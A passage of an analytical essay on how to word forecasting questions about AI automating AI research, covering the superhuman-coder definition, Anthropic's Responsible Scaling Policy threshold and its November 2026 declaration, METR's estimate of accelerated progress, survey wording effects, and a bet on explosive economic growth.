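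The *AI 2027* scenario uses a narrower threshold called the "superhuman coder". In the forecast published with the scenario, a company reaches it when 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the agents would do at least 900 times the coding work of the human engineers. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run, so a company with a superhuman coder might still need its researchers. A system that did all the coding at human speed and cost could replace every programmer and still fall far short of the threshold.

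| Threshold | What would settle it | Why nobody is likely to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation | The leading company's rate of progress after its technical staff leave | No company would dismiss them for a test |
| Parity | The same, plus its rate of progress without AI | It would have to run both experiments |
| Superhuman coder | Timed coding tasks and the cost of running the agents | The tasks and costs are company secrets |
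| Anthropic's AI-research threshold | Measured progress, or the company's own expectations | Outsiders see only part of the evidence |

The superhuman coder is the easiest of the first three to test, because a company could time its agents against its engineers without dismissing anyone. For parity, taking away the AI is a more realistic experiment than taking away the people, but it is also becoming difficult. From August 2025, METR paid 57 open-source developers $50 an hour to do tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. As AI agents became common, METR (2026) found it harder to recruit developers and keep them in the study. If the people who rely most on AI refuse to take part, such a study will underestimate how much work would slow down without AI.

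A company could get some evidence by comparing its progress during an accidental week-long AI outage with its progress during a holiday week when most of the staff are away. This comparison wouldn't show what happens over a year, because agents might carry on for a week with goals that people had already set and then run out of good ideas.

### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks has a threshold of this kind. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. One is full replacement, which requires Anthropic's models to be able to substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do their work for $5 billion a year would count.

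The other way to meet the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in its models' overall capabilities at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

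Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In its policy's example, computing power triples in a year and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective, for a ninefold improvement overall. A company that doubled this rate would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If AI doubled only the rate of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, the total improvement would be 27-fold (3 × 9), equal to a year and a half of progress at the old rate. To double the overall rate with computing still tripling, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three times their old rate.

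Earlier versions had different standards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 text, which set the threshold at automating the job of one entry-level researcher working remotely, as judged by performance on representative tasks. The baseline for acceleration was the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Readers pointed out that version 3.0, published in February 2026, could mean either doubled productivity or doubled progress, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress. The policy went through five versions between February and July, although not all of them changed this threshold. A forecasting question about the threshold should name a version, because a model that could replace one junior researcher may be far from replacing the whole staff.

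### Staff opinions and measurements in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it was still using the entry-level standard. It concluded that the model did not meet the standard, but admitted that this conclusion required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Later that month, Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also drew on unpublished tests of research ability and on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

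METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and argued that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. It also cited its earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down by about 19%, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

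The gap between opinion and measurement was even wider by October. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because one person's gain is different from the whole company's.

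Even accurate answers would not have implied twelvefold progress. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the researcher finishes the same work only about 1.6 times as fast. Experiments also need chips, and faster researchers may spend longer waiting for them.

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, relied much more on measurements. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, and about 15 interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95%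 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change.

Outsiders could not have found all of this from public models. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In July, Wiblin had judged from the public scores that progress was back on its old trend after a jump with Claude Mythos Preview. He warned that he had only two data points and that another acceleration would be important.

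METR's figures are uncertain in both directions. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 10% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.7. But the rate could rise further as AI takes over more of the research, and METR saw no clear obstacle to that in the next 12 months.

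The public also has to take much on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate.

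### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

On 2 November Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might soon reach the threshold, but that it had not found that any current model exceeded it. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that the company admitted it had sometimes been slow to recognise faster progress. By 10 November Anthropic had amended the filing to treat the threshold as met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) describes the change as a reassessment of risk that need not reflect any new technical discovery.

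Because Anthropic's threshold includes the words "observe or expect", it can be met before any acceleration happens. This is sensible in a safety policy, because a company that waits for proof of acceleration may start its precautions too late. But the answer to a forecasting question with this wording would depend on what Anthropic's managers believed on a particular date, so even someone who knew exactly how fast AI would improve couldn't answer it from that knowledge alone. The threshold would also remain met if the expected acceleration never came.

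Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's view that, judging by METR's report and the policy's wording, Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That is a reasonable reading, since METR's central estimate was 1.9, or about double, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But a strict judge could object that 1.9 is less than 2 and that the confidence interval starts at 1.5. Anthropic didn't have to settle this because it relied on expectations.

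It is even clearer that Anthropic had not replaced its researchers. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarized METR's findings as showing that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A question about whether AI had "automated AI research" could therefore resolve as yes in November 2026 if it used Anthropic's threshold, but would almost certainly have resolved as no if it used Cotra's threshold of near-full automation.

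Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds most of the evidence, and decides whether the threshold is met. McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company may deny reaching a threshold that burdens it, and a comparison by METR gives some support to this concern. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

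By November, though, Anthropic also had reasons to say yes. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains, so investors might welcome the news. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks. And the declaration was less burdensome than it might seem. At this threshold Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. It had launched the security projects by April. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them on its own.

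The declaration is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but weaker evidence of what its models can do. It would have been a more convincing admission if it had forced the company to stop training. It helped that METR, an outside group, had published its own estimate five days earlier, but Anthropic chose how much of the reasoning the public could read.

As with any developer's announcement, a question author can ask separately whether the company will declare an acceleration and whether the acceleration has occurred. The second question might be whether METR, or another named evaluator with access to internal data, will publish a central estimate of the rate of progress that is at least twice a fixed baseline. This still depends on the company granting access, so the question needs a rule for how to settle it if no report appears.

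### "Every task" and "every occupation"

Wording can move forecasts even when no company has a stake in the answer. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do *every task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do *every occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines. This table shows the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

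| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. That gap is much larger than the 13 years by which the "every task" forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

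The earlier questions may be part of the explanation. Before the question about every occupation, respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had to think of a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. This may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. People may also think of a task as tidy, with a clear result, and of an occupation as including responsibility, physical presence and dealing with other people. If so, the later date partly reflects the unlisted work that makes whole-job thresholds attractive.

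The experts gave much earlier dates for single tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also asked about 39 specific achievements. The combined forecast gave several at least a 50% chance by 2028, including building a website that processes payments and writing a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new one. A journalist could therefore cite the same group of experts for a headline that puts powerful AI in 2028, 2047 or 2116, depending on the question used.

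The respondents answered in 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work, and they expected AI to take until around the middle of the century to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. Their dates are probably too late. The effect of the wording is better established, because all three surveys found a large gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations.

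### A bet on economic growth

Economic statistics avoid some of these difficulties. Nobody has to imagine dismissing a workforce or decide what "every task" means, and the body that publishes the figure usually has no stake in the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet that five people made in August 2026 on whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 in total that it would, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it would not.

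The fast-growth side of the bet wins if real GDP per person in the United States rises by at least 15% within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Real GDP is the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation. Real GDP per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so winning requires about seven years of normal growth in a single year.

Growth is measured from the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier, so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count as explosive growth. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 90 in a recession and then rises to 104 within a year. It has grown almost 16% from the low point but only 4% from the old peak, so the fast-growth side would not win.

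Other rules settle questions that a vaguer bet would have left open. Only human beings count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. The bet names an exact data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If the growth figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. The rule for disputes is the weakest, because the bettors have not yet chosen the arbiter.

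At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even with a 20% chance of winning, though neither side necessarily believes that is the probability. No third party holds the money in escrow, so bettors also have to consider whether the others will pay. If there were a 10% chance that the losers wouldn't pay the fast-growth side, its break-even chance would rise to about 22%. Money may also be worth less to the fast-growth side if it wins, because incomes would be rising very fast, so somebody who gave fast growth a 30% chance could reasonably decline the bet.

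The result will be easy to check but hard to interpret, because the criterion doesn't mention AI and growth this fast can have other causes. American GDP grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943 because of war production. If the fast-growth side won in peacetime, that would still be very strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy, since nothing else seems likely to cause such growth by 2033.

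A loss would be much weaker evidence about AI's abilities. Suppose AI could rapidly expand only the industries that produce 20% of GDP, and output per person in the rest stayed the same. Those industries would have to grow by 75% in one year to raise the total by 15%. AI might be able to do all office work and still not achieve this, because houses take time to build, factories need permits and power stations, and companies take years to reorganise. GDP can also understate AI's progress when prices fall, as can measures that weight tasks by pay.

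The bet will also resolve late. If no quarter qualifies, the no-growth side wins when the bureau first publishes its figure for the last quarter of 2033, in early 2034. AI could have become able to replace most office workers two years before that, without the statistics yet showing explosive growth. A question that resolves after mass unemployment has begun would be of little use to a government that wanted time to prepare for it.

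AI companies' revenue is a faster economic measure, and a more direct one because customers are paying for AI itself. Cotra's median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. By May, Anthropic alone had reached an annualised $47 billion, and Wiblin calculated that its recent growth, if sustained for a year, would multiply its revenue by 85. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would have matched the output of the world economy in early 2028.

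Anthropic's revenue growth soon slowed to 45% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply revenue by only about 4.4 over a year. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of some Claude models, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Someone who judged AI progress by Anthropic's sales would have concluded that it was slowing down, even though METR found that, in some of those months, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.
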